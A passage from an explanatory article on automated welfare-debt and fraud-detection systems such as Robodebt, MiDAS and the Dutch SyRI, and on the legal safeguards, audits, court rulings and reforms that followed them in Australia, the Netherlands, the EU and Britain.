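Getting the questionnaire to more people would have reduced the number of false accusations, but a failure to reply still would not have been evidence of fraud. In the earlier example of 1,000 former claimants in Michigan, 80% never saw the questionnaire, and the agency wrongly accused 720 honest people. If only 10% had missed it, the agency would have wrongly accused 90. But it would have accused just 10 liars, so 90% of its findings would still have been wrong.

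The letter also has to explain the grounds. Someone who received a Robodebt letter could truthfully confirm the annual total from the tax office without knowing that the department would treat it as steady pay. A sentence explaining this would have given people with irregular work a reason to object.

The royal commission recommended that people be able to deal with Services Australia online, by phone or in person, and that agencies explain in plain language on their websites how they automate decisions. From December 10, 2026, organizations in Australia must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, this requirement can apply to ordinary software, even if a person makes the final decision. It could therefore have applied to Robodebt's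 calculator. But people can't learn from a general policy on a website that an agency is about to accuse them, or why.

The Dutch cabinet rejected two changes that would have helped people who receive a confusing letter. According to Stultiens, it refused to extend the deadline for objecting to a decision to 12 months, or to create a right to personal contact, arguing against the latter that not every dealing with the government can involve a conversation. He replied that most people don't need a conversation, and that the right is for those who do. His argument is persuasive, since parents in the scandal spent years trying to find out what they had done wrong.

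### Recovery paused during an appeal

Grant Bauserman protested in time, but Michigan took his tax refund before it had dealt with his protest. Pausing collection until the protest was resolved would have let him keep the refund. A pause would not have helped Amato, who learned of her debt only after the department had taken her refund, so this safeguard depends on proper notice.

A pause also gives dishonest people a reason to appeal. But if their appeals fail, the agency usually gets its money later, whereas an honest person who loses a refund may miss the rent.

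The royal commission recommended that Services Australia stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. The agency has since developed a new program for managing debts, according to the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. But Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* reports that in July 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service complained that the agency still recovered debts by default while they were under review.

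The council also wants the government to restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which parliament abolished in 2016. The March 2026 update still listed this as unfinished. The limit would spare people from finding very old payslips, but it would probably have done little to stop Robodebt, because the scheme's oldest records were about five years old when it began.

Michigan has a stricter limit. State auditors warned in a report covered by Bridge Michigan that a three-year deadline for recovering some pandemic payments would pass in April 2023. The agency might then lose the chance to investigate billions of dollars in overpayments as possible fraud. That is a drawback, but MiDAS had reopened claims up to six years old, and an agency with a deadline has to investigate while people still have their records.

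Michigan legislators also reduced the penalties for fraud at the end of 2017. In 2022 the agency waived repayment of $555 million that it had paid to 76,000 people before deciding they weren't eligible. Waivers protect people who spent the money in good faith, though the agency could have avoided many of these debts by applying the right eligibility rules.

### Audits and published rules

An auditor who compared a few hundred Robodebt debts with employers' pay records would have found the fault within weeks. The same check would have worked in Michigan. The check requires someone outside the agency who has the power to see the cases and the rules.

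The Dutch government fought hard to keep one such system secret. Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) combined data from the tax authority, the police, municipalities and other bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud. It was separate from the risk model for childcare and rent benefits. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how it worked:

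1. The participating bodies and the Ministry of Social Affairs agreed on a risk model.
2. A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau combined their data and replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software compared the coded records with the model's risk indicators.
4. The foundation restored the names in suspicious cases and sent them to the ministry, which examined them further.

The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year or a person who had several garages and had owned several vehicles. It kept the actual models, the software and the ministry's method of examination secret, even from parliament, because it feared fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. The data protection authority and the Council of State had criticized the plans for setting hardly any limits on the data, but parliament then passed the legislation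 without debate.

Six organizations, including a trade union and a group of human rights lawyers, sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could legitimately fight fraud and use new technology to do it, but they found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. It allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, and the state had not explained, even to the court, how the system reached its results.

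Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the ruling applies only to the SyRI legislation and leaves the government free to use other fraud detection systems. It also came too late to affect the childcare model, which the department had last run in November 2019. The ruling still helps people challenge other secret systems, because it makes it harder for a government to defend a system it refuses to explain.

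The government's fear of helping fraudsters has some merit, since someone who knows the exact score that triggers a check can try to stay below it. An agency can address this by giving an auditor full access and publishing only the general rules. Publishing Robodebt's formula would have helped cheats little, because they couldn't change what their employers had told the tax office.

In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Taking part was voluntary, so an agency could leave out the system that most needed scrutiny. Stultiens said that the cabinet had refused to increase the budget of the data protection authority, which ruled against the use of nationality in the benefits department's risk model.

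The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Agencies must register such a system, assess its effect on people's rights, and have trained people oversee it. The law also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

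The EU AI Act would probably have missed two of the three scandals, even if all the countries had been in the EU. It isn't meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, which leaves out some of the simplest and most harmful systems for accusing people of fraud, including Robodebt's averaging and the part of MiDAS that decided cases. The Dutch risk model learned from data, so it fits the Act's definition of AI much better, though officials could have argued that it only chose whom to check and did not judge eligibility.

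### Has Australia kept its promises?

In recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, the royal commission asked the government to consider two safeguards covering all automated decisions. The first is a single legal framework under which people could have decisions reviewed and experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second is a body that would monitor and audit the systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. Neither was in place by late 2026.

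The government has moved slowly. It held a public consultation on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months later, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) said the government was still "considering the development" of a framework. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, again listed the framework as something to develop. BTW Media reports that the March 2026 update also described the audit function and parts of the work on data exchanges as ongoing.

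In the meantime, the public can find out very little about which agencies automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report by Australia's information commissioner, examined 23 agencies that the law allows to do so. In October 2025, only four disclosed in their official publications that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy or guidelines on it. Some of the others may not automate anything, but outside evidence suggested that two probably did without disclosing it.

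Ministers can reasonably argue that they took the royal commission seriously. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The royal commission counts 57, including a closing comment on Cabinet secrecy that the government rejected. By late 2024 the government had fully implemented 28 of the 56, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*, and Services Australia reported finishing 25 of the 26 it was responsible for.

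Some of these changes address failures that kept Robodebt going. The tribunal that replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024 has new arrangements for publishing important social security decisions, and a 2025 law strengthened oversight bodies such as the Ombudsman. The government can also now hold former agency heads to account for breaking the public service's code of conduct. ACOSS (2025), though critical of the government, welcomed the Ombudsman's stronger powers and a new channel for people who represent claimants.

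The critics' best argument is that the unfinished recommendations are the ones that deal most directly with software. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney blames a culture that put budgets above people's lives and calls for binding rules on transparency, safeguards and oversight. Training lawyers and rewriting letters are worthwhile, but neither gives an outsider the power to inspect and test a system.

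On September 7, 2026, Chaney introduced a bill to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. A summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that call for judgment. The bill would also give people a right to review and require that staff be able to override high-risk decisions. It would have blocked MiDAS's overnight findings of fraud, and probably Robodebt too, because it prohibits unlawful automation. But Chaney is an independent, so the bill has little chance of passing without government support.

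### Britain's bank-account checks

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives Britain's Department for Work and Pensions a new way to find overpayments. The department can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and seem to break the eligibility rules. The first benefits covered are Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, which supports people who are ill or disabled. For example, a bank might report that a person on Universal Credit has more than £16,000, the usual limit on savings.

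The government argues that it needs this power because claimants can hide savings that no other record would reveal. Civil liberties groups object that banks will search the accounts of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

The law does well on the first of the six safeguards, since parliament debated the power and expressly approved it. Whether it does well on evidence depends largely on how the department uses the power. A bank can see an account's balance but may not know that the money belongs to a relative or comes from a compensation payment that the benefit rules ignore. A high balance, like a mismatch in tax records, is therefore a good reason to ask the claimant questions, but not to stop their benefit.

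Ministers have promised that a member of staff will make every decision about a person's benefit. Human review has a poor record, so this promise will do little to protect claimants unless staff have the time and authority to reject a flag and the department checks how often they do.

The Act also lets the department take money directly from the bank accounts of people who owe it a debt and no longer receive benefits. It must first give them notice and a chance to respond, and they can ask for a review and then appeal. This is better protection than Amato and Bauserman had, provided that the notice reaches people who have moved or stopped opening letters from an agency they no longer deal with.

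An independent reviewer has to report every year on how the department uses the bank checks. The most useful number in those reports would be the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. None of the three agencies in the scandals measured this until it was too late.
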